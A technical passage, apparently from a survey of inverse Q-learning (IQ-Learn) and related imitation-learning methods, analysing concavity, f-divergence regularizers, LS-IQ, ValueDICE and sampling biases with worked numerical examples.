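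Their counterexample has two steps and no discounting. The agent starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Rewards come only in the second step, where action a earns θx in state x and θy in state y, and action b earns nothing. The data are a single trajectory in which the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a. The first three rows of the table give their values of the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The last row averages the two Q-functions instead of the two rewards.

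| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| θx = 2, θy = 4 | 1.292 |
| θx = −4, θy = 2 | 1.480 |
| Average of the two rewards (θx = −1, θy = 3) | 1.643 |
| Average of the two Q-functions | 1.362 |

The average of the two rewards fits worse than either reward. The average of the two Q-functions has a loss of 1.362, which is below the average of their two losses, 1.386, as convexity requires.

The softmax formula explains the difference. As a function of Q, the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave. As a function of the reward, without discounting, it is r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s). Both soft values are convex in the reward, so their difference need not be concave. If transitions are deterministic, the soft values cancel along a trajectory, and its log-probability is the total reward minus V at the initial state, which is concave.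 If transitions are random, the expected V(s') differs from V at the state the agent reached, so the cancellation is incomplete. With unlimited data, these differences average out.

Working with Q still has a disadvantage when the rewards are restricted to a linear family. As described earlier, the average of two permitted Q-functions may not be permitted. Here the average corresponds to a reward of 0.39 for action b in the first step, although every reward in the original family is zero there.

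### Flat directions and uniqueness

A concave function can have many maxima. With φ(x) = x, J* is the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the expert's data, and its second derivative in a direction d simplifies to

−Σ ρ_E(s) Var(s), with the sum over states.

This is zero only if d doesn't depend on the action in any state that the expert visits. If the expert visits every state, the maximizing Q is therefore unique up to an added function c(s), and adding c(s) doesn't change J*. In the two-state example, the maxima form a plane, because separate constants can be added to Q at A and B. The starting values determine which point on the plane gradient ascent reaches.

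Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The max-min objective is flat in exactly the directions that leave the trajectory distribution unchanged. These are potential shaping and changes to the reward at state-action pairs the agent never reaches.

Several papers overstate uniqueness. Garg and colleagues say that J* has a unique maximum right after proving it concave, but uniqueness also requires a strongly convex regularizer, as they note earlier for the original problem. Bui and colleagues say that convexity guarantees a unique solution, but the loss they write down has φ(x) = x, so it has the flat directions described above. Hoang and colleagues say the same of the IQ-Learn objective without a penalty. In these cases the policy is unique in the states that the expert visits, but Q and the reward aren't.

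With the chi-squared φ, L* is strictly concave if the expert visits every state-action pair. Then there is only one best reward and, because T* is one-to-one, only one best Q. But J* can be almost flat around that Q. In the one-state example, adding 10 to both values of the best Q lowers J* by 0.25 when γ = 0.9, but by only 0.0025 when γ = 0.99.

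## Which divergences and reward regularizers does the method accommodate?

The function φ penalizes rewards and determines which statistical distance the learned policy minimizes between its occupancy measure ρ and the expert's ρ_E. Every standard f-divergence corresponds to some choice of φ. Total variation and the Wasserstein-1 distance correspond to constraints on the reward, which are harder to impose on Q.

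### From a penalty to a distance

Penalties and distances are linked by the convex conjugate. For a convex function ψ, this is

ψ*(x) = max over y of x·y − ψ(y).

If y is a single number and ψ(y) = cy², then xy − ψ(y) is largest at y = x/(2c), so ψ*(x) = x²/(4c). Halving the penalty doubles the conjugate. If ψ is zero everywhere, nothing limits y, so ψ* is zero at x = 0 and infinite everywhere else.

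For a fixed policy, the reward appears in L(π,r) only through E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] − ψ(r). This is a linear function of r with coefficients ρ_E − ρ, minus a convex penalty, so its maximum over rewards is ψ*(ρ_E − ρ). L is concave in r and convex in ρ, and the occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. By the minimax theorem, the maximum and minimum can change places:

max over r, min over π, of L(π,r) = min over π of [ψ*(ρ_E − ρ) − H(π)].

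Ho and Ermon prove this and interpret ψ* as a measure of how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. With no penalty on rewards, any mismatch makes ψ* infinite, so the learner must match the expert exactly.

For ψ(r) = E_ρE[r − φ(r)], the distance becomes

d(ρ,ρ_E) = max over r of E_ρE[φ(r)] − E_ρ[r].

### The f-divergences

If the reward can be any function, this maximization splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. Let t = ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a). The pair contributes ρ_E(s,a)·f(t) to the distance, where

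f(t) = max over x of φ(x) − tx.

As a maximum of linear functions of t, f is convex. The total is E_ρE[f(ρ/ρ_E)], which is the f-divergence D_f(ρ‖ρ_E) as long as f(1) = 0. Taking the conjugate again recovers φ from f, and the best reward follows from the slope of f:

φ(x) = −f*(−x) and r = −f'(ρ/ρ_E).

Garg and colleagues derive the same formulas from a general variational formula for f-divergences. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008) used such a formula to estimate divergences and density ratios from samples by convex optimization.

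The order of the two distributions matters for the change of variables. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) puts the expert first, as D_f(ρ_E‖ρ), so the variational formula averages the nonlinear function f* over the learner's distribution. The telescoping identity can remove the learner's average of r, but not its average of a nonlinear function of r. This limit on the order doesn't exclude any f-divergence, because D_f(ρ_E‖ρ) equals D_g(ρ‖ρ_E) with g(t) = t·f(1/t).

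Suppose the expert visits two state-action pairs with frequencies ρ_E = (0.8, 0.2) and the learner visits them with frequencies ρ = (0.5, 0.5). The ratios t = ρ/ρ_E are 0.625 and 2.5. The chi-squared divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives φ(x) = x − x²/4 and r = 2(1 − t). The reward is 0.75 for the first pair, which the learner visits too rarely, and −3 for the second. The distance is 0.8 · 0.141 + 0.2 · 2.25 = 0.5625.

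| Distance | φ(x) | Allowed rewards | Best reward | Example | Is φ non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ) | log(1 + x) | above −1 | ρ_E/ρ − 1 | 0.600, −0.600 | Yes |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ‖ρ_E) | 1 − e^(−x) | any | log(ρ_E/ρ) | 0.470, −0.916 | Yes |
| Chi-squared | x − x²/4 | any | 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E) | 0.750, −3.000 | Only up to x = 2 |
| Squared Hellinger | x/(1 + x) | above −1 | √(ρ_E/ρ) − 1 | 0.265, −0.368 | Yes |
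| Jensen–Shannon (doubled) | log(2 − e^(−x)) | above −log 2 | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ) | 0.262, −0.357 | Yes |
| Total variation | x | −½ to ½ | ½ where ρ_E > ρ, −½ where ρ_E < ρ | 0.5, −0.5 | Yes |
| Wasserstein-1 | x | slope at most 1 | no general formula | 0.5, −0.5 if the pairs are 1 apart | Yes |

The last column matters because J* is guaranteed to be concave only if φ never decreases. The conjugate formula can also be written as φ(x) = min over t of f(t) + tx, where each t gives a line in x with slope t. Since t is a ratio of occupancies, it can't be negative, so none of these lines slopes downward and their minimum never decreases. The chi-squared formula x − x²/4 does decrease once x exceeds 2, but only because it takes the minimum over negative t as well. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of the conjugate that excludes negative ratios, which for chi-squared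 gives the capped function from the previous section.

### Shifted rewards and the GAIL penalty

Adding k(t − 1) to f lowers every reward by k but doesn't change the divergence, because the average of ρ/ρ_E − 1 under ρ_E is zero. The table uses the version of f that makes the reward zero wherever the two occupancies match. Garg and colleagues use f(t) = t log t for reverse KL, which lowers both rewards in the example by 1 compared with the table, to −0.530 and −1.916. Their version for forward KL raises every reward by 1.

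These shifts don't affect the policy if the process never ends. If episodes end and the reward afterwards is zero, positive rewards encourage the learner to prolong an episode and negative rewards encourage it to finish early. Al-Hafez and colleagues describe these survival and termination biases and note that the choice of divergence determines which bias appears.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) uses only positive rewards. Ho and Ermon construct its penalty from a loss function ℓ for classifying state-action pairs as the expert's or the learner's. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the penalty on a cost x as −x + ℓ(−ℓ⁻¹(−x)). Substituting the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) and x = −r gives r − log(1 − e^(−r)), so φ(r) = log(1 − e^(−r)) for positive r. Apart from a constant, this is the Jensen–Shannon entry in the table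 with every reward raised by log 2. In the example, the rewards become 0.956 and 0.336.

Other imitation methods also fit this framework. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) classifies behavioural cloning (supervised learning of the expert's actions) under KL divergence and GAIL under Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also notes that such methods minimize only a lower bound on the divergence. A neural network can't represent every reward, and maximizing over fewer rewards gives a smaller value. The computed divergence can therefore be small even when the policy is far from the expert.

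IQ-Learn can also be derived without starting from inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) considers an agent that maximizes reward minus an f-divergence from a fixed dataset. If the reward is zero and the dataset comes from an expert, the agent only minimizes D_f(ρ‖ρ_E). Sikchi and colleagues show that the Q-values are the Lagrange multipliers for the flow conditions on ρ, and that IQ-Learn is an instance of this problem with a soft Bellman operator.

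### Squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence comes from penalizing squared rewards. With ψ(r) = cE_ρE[r²], φ is x − cx². The best reward is (1 − t)/(2c), and f(t) is (1 − t)²/(4c), so the learner minimizes

χ²(ρ,ρ_E)/(4c) − H(π).

A larger c means smaller rewards and less pressure to match the expert. Setting c = ¼ gives the entry in the table.

Garg and colleagues relate α to this constant in two ways. Their summary of regularizers has the penalty αr², so α = c. Their implementation section has φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), so α = 1/(4c). Increasing α strengthens the penalty in the first case and weakens it in the second. The two definitions agree only at α = ½. *RIZE* (2025), which develops an adaptive regularizer, also starts from IQ-Learn's squared penalty.

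SPRINQL penalizes the squared difference from a reference reward r̄ instead. If the penalty is c(r − r̄)², averaged over a mixture of demonstrations with occupancy ρ_U, the best reward is r̄ + (1 − ρ/ρ_U)/(2c). Substituting it gives the distance

E_ρU[r̄] − E_ρ[r̄] + χ²(ρ,ρ_U)/(4c).

The first term is constant. The second means the learner also maximizes the reference reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If c is very large, the chi-squared term disappears and the demonstrations affect the policy only through r̄. This calculation applies to Hoang and colleagues' original objective, not to the lower bound that their algorithm maximizes.

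### Limits on the reward

With φ(x) = x and a restricted set of rewards, the distance is an integral probability metric, the largest value of E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] over that set. If rewards must lie between −R and R, it equals 2R times the total variation distance. If rewards must be K-Lipschitz (with slope at most K), it equals K times the Wasserstein-1 distance. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the expert drives on one side of a line on the road and the learner drives just on the other, total variation can be at its maximum of 1 while Wasserstein-1 is small.

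Ho and Ermon show that older apprenticeship-learning algorithms use smaller reward classes. For example, if rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has length at most 1, the metric is the distance between the policy's and the expert's average feature vectors. This distance is zero for any policy that matches the expert's averages, even if it otherwise behaves quite differently. A small class makes the problem easier, but the learned policy may not imitate the expert.

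IQ-Learn searches over Q, so it has to turn these limits on rewards into limits on Q. For total variation, it uses the tanh bound on Q described earlier, but this bound doesn't keep the rewards within their limits. With R = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and four actions, |Q| can reach about 189 and rewards about 374.

A tighter range for Q helps only partly. A uniformly random policy always collects the full entropy bonus, so the soft-optimal Q-values for rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 lie between about 87 and 187. But a Q-function within this range can still give a reward of almost 100. The original bound is so loose that it barely regularizes. In a problem with one state, it lets two Q-values differ by 377, while the reward limit lets them differ by at most 1.

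Enforcing the reward limit exactly can also make the set of allowed Q-functions non-convex. Since T*Q is concave in Q, a lower limit on rewards gives a convex set, but an upper limit generally doesn't, as the earlier example with a limit of 2 showed. The other f-divergences in the table above avoid this problem because they have no upper limit on rewards. For total variation, replacing the upper limit with φ(x) = min(x, ½) avoids it too. The distance stays the same because raising a reward above ½ no longer increases φ but still increases the learner's average reward. The remaining lower limit gives a convex set, and φ is concave and never decreases, so the problem over Q is concave.

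A smooth Q can give a reward that isn't smooth, as noted earlier, and a smooth reward can give a Q that isn't smooth. Suppose two starting points are 0.1 apart. One leads to place A and the other to place B, which is far from A, and the agent stays where it arrives. There is only one action everywhere, and γ = 0.9. A reward of 5 at A, −5 at B and zero at the starting points can be 1-Lipschitz. The values of A and B are then 50 and −50, so Q is 45 at one starting point and −45 at the other, a slope of 900. If Q has those same values of 5, −5 and zero instead, it can be 1-Lipschitz, but the rewards at the starting points are −4.5 and 4.5, a slope of 90.

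For Wasserstein-1, Garg and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes. The penalty gives the intended distance only if it applies to the reward. Limiting the slope of Q gives a similar result only where nearby state-action pairs lead to nearby states.

### Matching the expert against entropy

Regularization usually prevents exact imitation. If ρ = ρ_E, their ratio is 1 everywhere, so the best reward under a smooth f-divergence is the constant −f'(1) for every state-action pair. With a constant reward, maximizing the soft objective means maximizing entropy, so the soft-optimal policy is uniform. Exact imitation is therefore a solution only if the expert acts uniformly at random. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it.

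Reverse KL has a simple solution when there is only one state. If the expert's action probabilities are p_E and the learner's are p, the objective is

KL(p‖p_E) − H(p) = 2Σ p log p − Σ p log p_E.

The minimum is at p proportional to √p_E. If the expert chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1, so the learner's odds are 2 to 1 and it chooses that action 67% of the time. The next table gives the results for the other distances. Garg and colleagues set the temperature, which multiplies the entropy in the objective, to 0.01 in many of their experiments.

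| Distance | Learner's probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 65.5% | 79.8% |
| Reverse KL | 66.7% | 79.8% |
| Chi-squared | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Squared Hellinger | 60.7% | 79.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon (doubled) | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Total variation | 73.1% | 80% |
| Wasserstein-1, with the actions 1 apart | 73.1% | 80% |

Some of the difference between the f-divergences comes from their scale. Multiplying f by 2 has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature. Ho and Ermon make the equivalent point about restricted reward classes, where enlarging the whole class by a constant factor reduces the influence of entropy.

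Total variation and Wasserstein-1 can produce exact imitation because they don't force the reward to be constant. When ρ = ρ_E, E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] is zero for every allowed reward, so exact imitation depends only on whether one of those rewards explains the expert's behaviour. At temperature 1, reward limits of −½ and ½ allow odds of at most e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is too low for this expert. At temperature 0.01, the same limits allow odds of up to e^100 to 1.

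A reference reward r̄ also changes the trade-off. Under SPRINQL's squared penalty, the best reward at an exact match is r̄ instead of a constant, so exact imitation is a solution if the demonstrated policy is soft-optimal for r̄.

### Where the expert has no data

Penalties averaged over ρ_E give no weight to the exit that no recorded trip takes, so they don't solve the earlier problem. If rewards have no lower limit, the optimal reward for that exit is still minus infinity. The chi-squared and reverse KL divergences are therefore infinite for any policy that sometimes takes the exit, including every softmax policy.

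Actions the expert rarely takes cause a milder form of the problem. If the expert's occupancy for a state-action pair is 0.001 and the learner's is 0.1, the chi-squared reward is 2(1 − 100) = −198. This pair alone adds 9.8 to the divergence.

The other f-divergences in the table remain finite in this situation because their rewards have a lower limit. With squared Hellinger, for example, the exit's reward can't fall below −1, so the exit adds only ρ to the distance. Forward KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the learner never visits a pair that the expert does. This can't happen with a softmax policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability.

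Al-Hafez and colleagues analyse a different remedy, which IQ-Learn already used in its continuous-control experiments. Their method, LS-IQ, averages the squared penalty over an equal mixture of the two occupancies, m = (ρ_E + ρ)/2. For each pair, the reward then maximizes

(ρ_E − ρ)r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ)r².

The solution is

r = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Substituting it gives a distance of χ²(ρ_E‖m)/c. In the earlier example, with c = ½, the rewards are 0.462 and −0.857. An exit that the expert never takes has a reward of −2, however often the learner takes it.

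The mixture divergence χ²(ρ_E‖m) is also at most 1, a value it reaches when the expert and policy distributions do not overlap. The distance in the objective is therefore at most 1/c. The main text of the LS-IQ paper incorrectly gives the bound on the divergence as ½, but the proof in its appendix gives 1 at the standard scaling.

Completing the square gives another interpretation of the method. Apart from a constant, the terms that depend on the reward equal

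−(c/2)E_ρE[(r − 1/c)²] − (c/2)E_ρ[(r + 1/c)²].

This is a least-squares problem in which expert data are labeled 1/c and learner data −1/c. The best reward for each state-action pair is the average of its labels. An earlier method, Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL), instead fixes the rewards at 1 for expert data and 0 for learner data.

The labels also set the scale of Q. Al-Hafez and colleagues estimate future entropy separately, so their Q-function contains only rewards and should lie between −1/(c(1 − γ)) and 1/(c(1 − γ)). They clip the training targets for Q to this range, which is −200 to 200 when c = ½ and γ = 0.99. Clipping prevents the values from exploding but, like the tanh bound, doesn't limit the rewards to the corresponding range. The mixture also makes the penalty depend on the learner's policy, so the softmax of Q is no longer exactly optimal and the policy update needs the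 correction described earlier.

Mixing in a fixed dataset avoids this dependence. ReCOIL, a method by Sikchi and colleagues, uses extra data with occupancy ρ_S, which may come from poor policies. It minimizes the divergence between βρ + (1 − β)ρ_S and βρ_E + (1 − β)ρ_S. The penalty is then an average over the expert and extra data, and the learner's average reward still telescopes. Only state-action pairs missing from both datasets can make the divergence infinite.

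ValueDICE uses a similar mixture with past experience from a replay buffer. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that this only minimizes a lower bound on the original KL divergence, so it may not recover the expert. The mixed divergence is smaller, but for β > 0 it is zero only when ρ = ρ_E, so minimizing it still recovers the expert if the distributions are exact and there is no entropy bonus. The objection is stronger when an entropy bonus competes with the weaker divergence or when data are limited.

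### The Donsker–Varadhan form of KL

ValueDICE's objective isn't an average of φ(r) over expert data. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, start from the Donsker–Varadhan formula for reverse KL, which in terms of rewards is

KL(ρ‖ρ_E) = max over r of −log E_ρE[e^(−r)] − E_ρ[r].

The best reward is log(ρ_E/ρ) plus a constant. The constant can take any value because raising every reward by k adds k to the first term and subtracts k from the second.

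They then replace r with Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')], which is the fixed-policy inverse operator without entropy. (Their function ν is −Q.) The learner's average telescopes as before, leaving

−log E_ρE[exp(−Q(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a')])] − (1 − γ)E[Q(s0,a0)].

ValueDICE maximizes this over Q and minimizes it over policies. Because it has no entropy bonus, exact imitation is a solution. The reward is then constant, so it contains no information about the expert's goals. Kostrikov and colleagues note that their change of variables assumes a bounded log-ratio between the two distributions, an assumption that fails wherever the expert has no data.

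The logarithm outside the average biases gradient estimates from small batches. With a batch of one transition, −log e^(−r) is r, so the exponential penalty disappears. In the example with ρ_E = (0.8, 0.2) and ρ = (0.5, 0.5), the true gradient is zero at the best rewards, 0.470 and −0.916. The single-transition gradient there averages 0.3 for the first reward and −0.3 for the second, so training would keep pushing the rewards apart. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, and with 256 transitions it is about 0.002. This is consistent with Kostrikov and colleagues' finding that remedies for the bias had a negligible effect on performance.

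The f-divergence formula for reverse KL avoids the outer logarithm. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that it leads to an algorithm similar to ValueDICE. Garg and colleagues propose the version with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, which gives

KL(ρ‖ρ_E) = max over r of 1 − E_ρE[e^(−r)] − E_ρ[r].

The best reward is again log(ρ_E/ρ), now without a free constant. Since −log z is never less than 1 − z, the Donsker–Varadhan formula estimates the true KL at least as closely as the replacement does for any imperfect reward. The replacement is less accurate, but it uses an average that can be estimated without bias from small batches, and it performed about as well in Garg and colleagues' ablation. Their paper prints the wrong sign before the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan formula and has −1 instead of +1 in the replacement. The wrong constant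 doesn't change which reward is best, but the wrong sign would make the maximum infinite.

A second bias, caused by random transitions, remains after the replacement. As with any nonlinear φ, using a single observed next state is exact only when transitions are deterministic. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) relates this bias to the double-sampling problem in reinforcement learning.

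Sun and colleagues avoid both biases by replacing KL with Wasserstein-1, whose formula contains only ordinary averages. But after changing variables, they apply the Lipschitz limit to the value-like function instead of the reward. They argue that this makes the reward Lipschitz too, but in the earlier example with two starting points, a Q-function with slope at most 1 gave a reward with slope 90. For a fixed policy, their objective is still an integral probability metric, but its reward class depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, so it is not the Wasserstein-1 distance they started from.

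## What does the objective become when it is estimated from demonstrations?

A program that maximizes J* has to estimate three averages from samples:

J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E_p0[V(s0)].

The average over the expert's state-action pairs is easy to estimate, because the demonstrations are samples of those pairs. Several kinds of data can be used to estimate the average over starting states, and the choice affects what the algorithm learns. The average over next states is the hardest to estimate, because φ is applied to it and the data usually contain only one next state for each action.

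### The starting-state term

The direct estimate takes the first state of each demonstration and averages V over those states. With a single demonstration, that means one state. The telescoping identity offers alternatives, since it holds for the occupancy measure μ of any policy:

E_μ[V(s) − γV(s')] = (1 − γ)E_p0[V(s0)].

V isn't inside φ here, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate. The transitions can come from the expert demonstrations alone or from the learner's past experience, which requires access to the environment during training. The learner's past experience mixes the occupancy measures of many policies, but the flow conditions are linear, so the mixture is also an occupancy measure. Garg and colleagues use only expert transitions when the learner has no access to the environment. When it does, they found that an equal mixture of expert and learner transitions worked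 best.

They avoid using start states alone because this term would then optimize Q only at those states, and V(s0) would overfit. Sampling can add to the problem, because ρ_E weights step t in proportion to γᵗ, but programs usually draw stored transitions with equal probability. In the two-state example, the expert's discounted weight on B is 1/7, but the expert spends 1/3 of all steps there over a long journey.

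Suppose a program weights all expert transitions equally in the first term, uses start states for the second term, and sets φ(x) = x. Raising both Q-values at B by 1 raises the rewards at B by 1 and lowers the rewards of actions leading to B by 0.5. Actions at B and actions leading to B each make up 1/3 of the data, so the first term rises by 1/6. The second term doesn't change, because every journey starts at A. The program can therefore raise its objective without limit by raising both Q-values at B equally, although this never changes the policy. With the correct discount weights, the reward changes cancel within the first term. If the second term instead uses the same equally weighted expert transitions as the first, the changes in the two terms cancel.

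Drawing learner transitions with equal weights also leaves a remainder. If the learner chooses each action half the time, it spends half its steps at B, more than the expert does. With the equal mixture of expert and learner data, lowering both Q-values at B by 1 raises the objective by 1/24. The estimate favours high values in states that the expert visits more often than the learner. A penalty on rewards keeps Q(s,a) close to γV(s'), so the two effects together would encourage actions that lead back to the expert's states. This may help in practice, but it comes from the sampling and isn't part of J*.

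### Expert data alone

If the second term uses expert transitions, the estimate for φ(x) = x becomes the average of

[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − [V(s) − γV(s')] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π_Q(a|s).

The objective is still the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, as in the earlier derivation from exact averages, so maximizing it is behavioural cloning. In recorded data, the same next state appears in both brackets, so the cancellation happens within each transition. It therefore holds for any sample size and any transition probabilities.

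In the two-state example, the expert's log-probabilities are −0.288 for staying at A, −1.386 for moving from A and −0.693 for either action at B. Weighting them by the expert's occupancy gives

0.643 · (−0.288) + 0.214 · (−1.386) + 0.143 · (−0.693) = −0.581,

the same value as before. No Q-function does better, because, as Kang shows, the log-likelihood equals −H(π_E) minus the average KL divergence from the expert's policy to π_Q.

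The objective no longer contains next states or the discount factor, so shuffling the recorded next states among the transitions would not change the result. Li and colleagues rely on the undiscounted case when they interpret language-model fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning.

When Q is the unknown and nothing restricts the reward, the fit doesn't depend on the transitions, even if the soft Bellman equation is imposed. The equation then only defines r and doesn't constrain Q, so the fit is the same as without it. In the standard approach that van der Laan and colleagues describe, the reward is the unknown instead, and the estimator maximizes the likelihood subject to the soft Bellman equation.

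### The offline chi-squared loss

Without access to the environment, the transitions therefore affect learning only through the regularizer. With a squared penalty of strength c, the program minimizes

−E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + cE_ρE[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])²].

The first term is the cloning loss. The second keeps rewards small and sets the level of Q in each state, which the first term does not determine. If γ = 0, the second term becomes a penalty on the squared Q-values, and the method is ordinary regularized cloning.

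Every state in this loss, including the next states, comes from an expert trajectory, so minimizing it doesn't update a tabular Q-function at any other state. A neural network may generalize to other states, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does so correctly. Learner transitions would bring those states into the second term of J*, but they would also prevent the cancellation that produced the cloning loss, so Garg and colleagues restrict this formula to the offline setting.

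The IQ-Learn paper points out that its loss has the same form as the conservative Q-learning loss with zero rewards. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) learns from a fixed dataset that includes rewards. One part of its loss raises Q for recorded actions and lowers log Σ exp Q(s,·), which keeps the method from overestimating actions missing from the data. The other part is the squared Bellman error, (r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))². Setting r to zero in this error gives the penalty in IQ-Learn.

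The squared term has a different meaning in each method. In conservative Q-learning it measures how badly Q fits a known reward, and the ideal value is zero. In IQ-Learn, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] is the reward being learned, and it should not generally be zero everywhere because such a reward would explain the behavior of very few experts. The gradients also usually differ, because implementations of conservative Q-learning treat γV(s') as a fixed target in each step, while IQ-Learn also differentiates V(s').

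### Likelihood and max-min on finite data

Maximizing likelihood and solving the original max-min problem give the same solutions when the averages are exact, but can give different ones on a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove both results for problems with a fixed number of steps. In their version of the max-min problem, the transition probabilities are known, and only the expert's average reward is estimated from data.

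The two losses differ because the soft values don't fully cancel along a trajectory with random transitions, as the discussion of concavity explained. Without discounting, the likelihood loss of one trajectory is

−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]).

The max-min loss is the expected value of V(s₁) minus the total reward. The residual between the two losses is the sum of each state's value minus its expected value, including the starting state. This sum reflects luck, and it usually doesn't average to zero over the recorded trajectories. If the starting state and every transition are deterministic, the residual is zero and the two losses are equal.

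In the two-step example from the same discussion, action b leads to x or y with equal probability, and the agent lands in y. With θx = 2 and θy = 4, the second-step soft values are 2.127 at x and 4.018 at y, so the expected value was 3.073. The luck is the amount by which the value at y exceeds this expectation, 0.946. Adding it to the max-min loss of 0.346 gives the likelihood loss of 1.292.

When the reward is unrestricted, chance outcomes in the demonstrations can distort the max-min estimate. Suppose a bridge is closed one time in ten, but a driver found it closed in two of ten recorded attempts. Potential shaping can raise the value of the closed-bridge state by any amount k without changing the policy or its likelihood. But the max-min loss falls by 0.1k per attempt, because the driver reached that state in 20% of attempts instead of the expected 10%. Since k can be arbitrarily large,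 the loss has no minimum. The offline version of IQ-Learn avoids this problem because it uses the observed next state in both terms, so the sampling error cancels.

Restricting the rewards to logarithms of policies also removes the effect of chance in the demonstrated transitions. Every soft value is then zero, so no state is better than expected, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the max-min problem is equivalent to maximum likelihood on any dataset. Behavioural cloning is therefore exact max-min inverse reinforcement learning for this class of rewards.

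Their main statistical result concerns rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. With n independent expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. The KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectories approaches its minimum over the reward class at the same rate. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave a rate of 1/√n for the excess loss, so a hundred times as much data guaranteed only a tenfold reduction, compared with a hundredfold reduction at the 1/n rate.

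The theorem requires a finite horizon, bounded features and weights, and a large enough n. The max-min loss must also curve upwards in every direction at the best weights, which excludes features that allow potential shaping. The error in the weights is measured relative to this curvature, so errors in directions that barely affect behaviour count for little. The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class, and the data don't have to cover every state. But the theorem doesn't apply to an unrestricted table of Q-values or to a neural network.

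When the dynamics are deterministic and the reward class contains the expert's reward, no estimator of the weights can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Random transitions add noise to the feature totals, and the max-min estimate may then need more data than maximum likelihood. But maximum likelihood is no longer convex in the reward in this case, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical.

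Behavioural cloning can achieve the same 1/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features, up to normalization. The better choice therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is simpler to describe. For example, a driver who only minimizes travel time has a simple reward but a policy that depends on the whole road network.

### The double-sampling problem

The regularizer needs φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]), but a recorded transition supplies only φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s')). For a concave φ, the average of the second expression is never higher than the first, and it is usually lower if the next state is random. For a penalty c·r², the usual formula for the variance gives the exact difference:

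cE[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²] = c·r(s,a)² + cγ²Var(V(s')).

Suppose V(s') is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its variance is 1. With γ = 0.9 and c = ¼, the penalty is too large by ¼ · 0.81 · 1 = 0.2025. More data doesn't reduce this bias, because the sample average converges to a value that includes it.

Other regularizers have a similar bias. For reverse KL, φ(r) contains the term e^(−r). Using single next states with the same two values multiplies the average of this term by ½(e^0.9 + e^−0.9), or about 1.43.

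The bias favours Q-functions that give similar values to all the states that could follow the same state and action. This mostly distorts the reward, because the algorithm can bring those values closer together by shifting all of a state's Q-values by the same amount, which doesn't make the expert's actions less likely. With r = log π, for example, every state's soft value is zero and the bias disappears.

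For an example, suppose a trip begins at a point where a random diversion sends the driver to junction X or junction Y with equal probability. X has one exit, Y has two, and every exit ends the trip. The driver's true reward is zero everywhere, so the driver chooses each exit at Y half the time. With γ = 0.9 and unlimited data, the offline chi-squared loss gives these results for any positive c:

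| | Average over next states | Single next states |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value at X | 0 | 0.164 |
| Soft value at Y | 0.693 | 0.529 |
| Reward for the exit at X | 0 | 0.164 |
| Reward for each exit at Y | 0 | −0.164 |

Both versions recover the driver's policy exactly, but the second infers a preference for X that the driver doesn't have. If the diversion ends and the driver can choose freely between the junctions, the true reward predicts that the driver will choose Y 65% of the time, while the biased reward predicts 58%.

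Deterministic dynamics avoid the problem because V(s') then has no variance. In a small table with random transitions, the program can average V over the recorded next states for the same state and action, and the bias shrinks as the counts grow. In a large or continuous state space, most state-action pairs occur only once. A simulator that can return to an earlier state could provide two independent next states, s'₁ and s'₂, for the same pair, which recorded demonstrations rarely do. The product (Q(s,a) − γV(s'₁))(Q(s,a) − γV(s'₂)) then has the correct average, r².

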